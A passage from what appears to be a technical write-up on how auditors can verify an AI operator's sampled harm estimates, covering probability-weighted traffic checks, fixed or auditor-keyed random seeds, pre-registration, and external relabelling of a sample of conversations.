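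Auditors can check the logged probabilities against frame counts. The sum of 1/π over all sampled interactions, harmful or not, should be close to the day's traffic. Under the near-optimal allocation with Poisson sampling, this sum has a standard deviation of about 37,000 on the example day, so it should usually fall between 925,000 and 1,075,000. If a fault discarded half of the selected interactions, the sum would be about 500,000. The frame counts should come from a separate system, such as billing, because a fault that keeps traffic from reaching the sampler may also keep it out of the sampler's own count.

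The operator also must fix the random seed before the day begins. Otherwise it could try several seeds on stored traffic and report the most favourable sample. Under the near-optimal allocation, about one seed in twenty would select three or fewer harmful cases, compared with the expected 7.7. But an operator that knows the seed in advance can predict which interactions people will review. The auditor could therefore supply a secret key to an isolated part of the system, which would combine it with each interaction's identifier to produce the random number. Revealing the key afterwards would let others repeat the selection. They could do this without any conversation text in the log, so the operator could still delete the unselected conversations.

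Registering the harm definition and the estimator in advance would prevent another kind of selective reporting. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts publicly before they looked at the production results. They later reported that a copying error in one registered comparison rate, 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, had made their method look better than it was.

The labels are the hardest part to verify because someone outside the company has to read private conversations. An auditor could do this on the company's systems. On the example day, rechecking about eight harmful verdicts and 100 randomly chosen harmless ones would take one person about five and a half hours.
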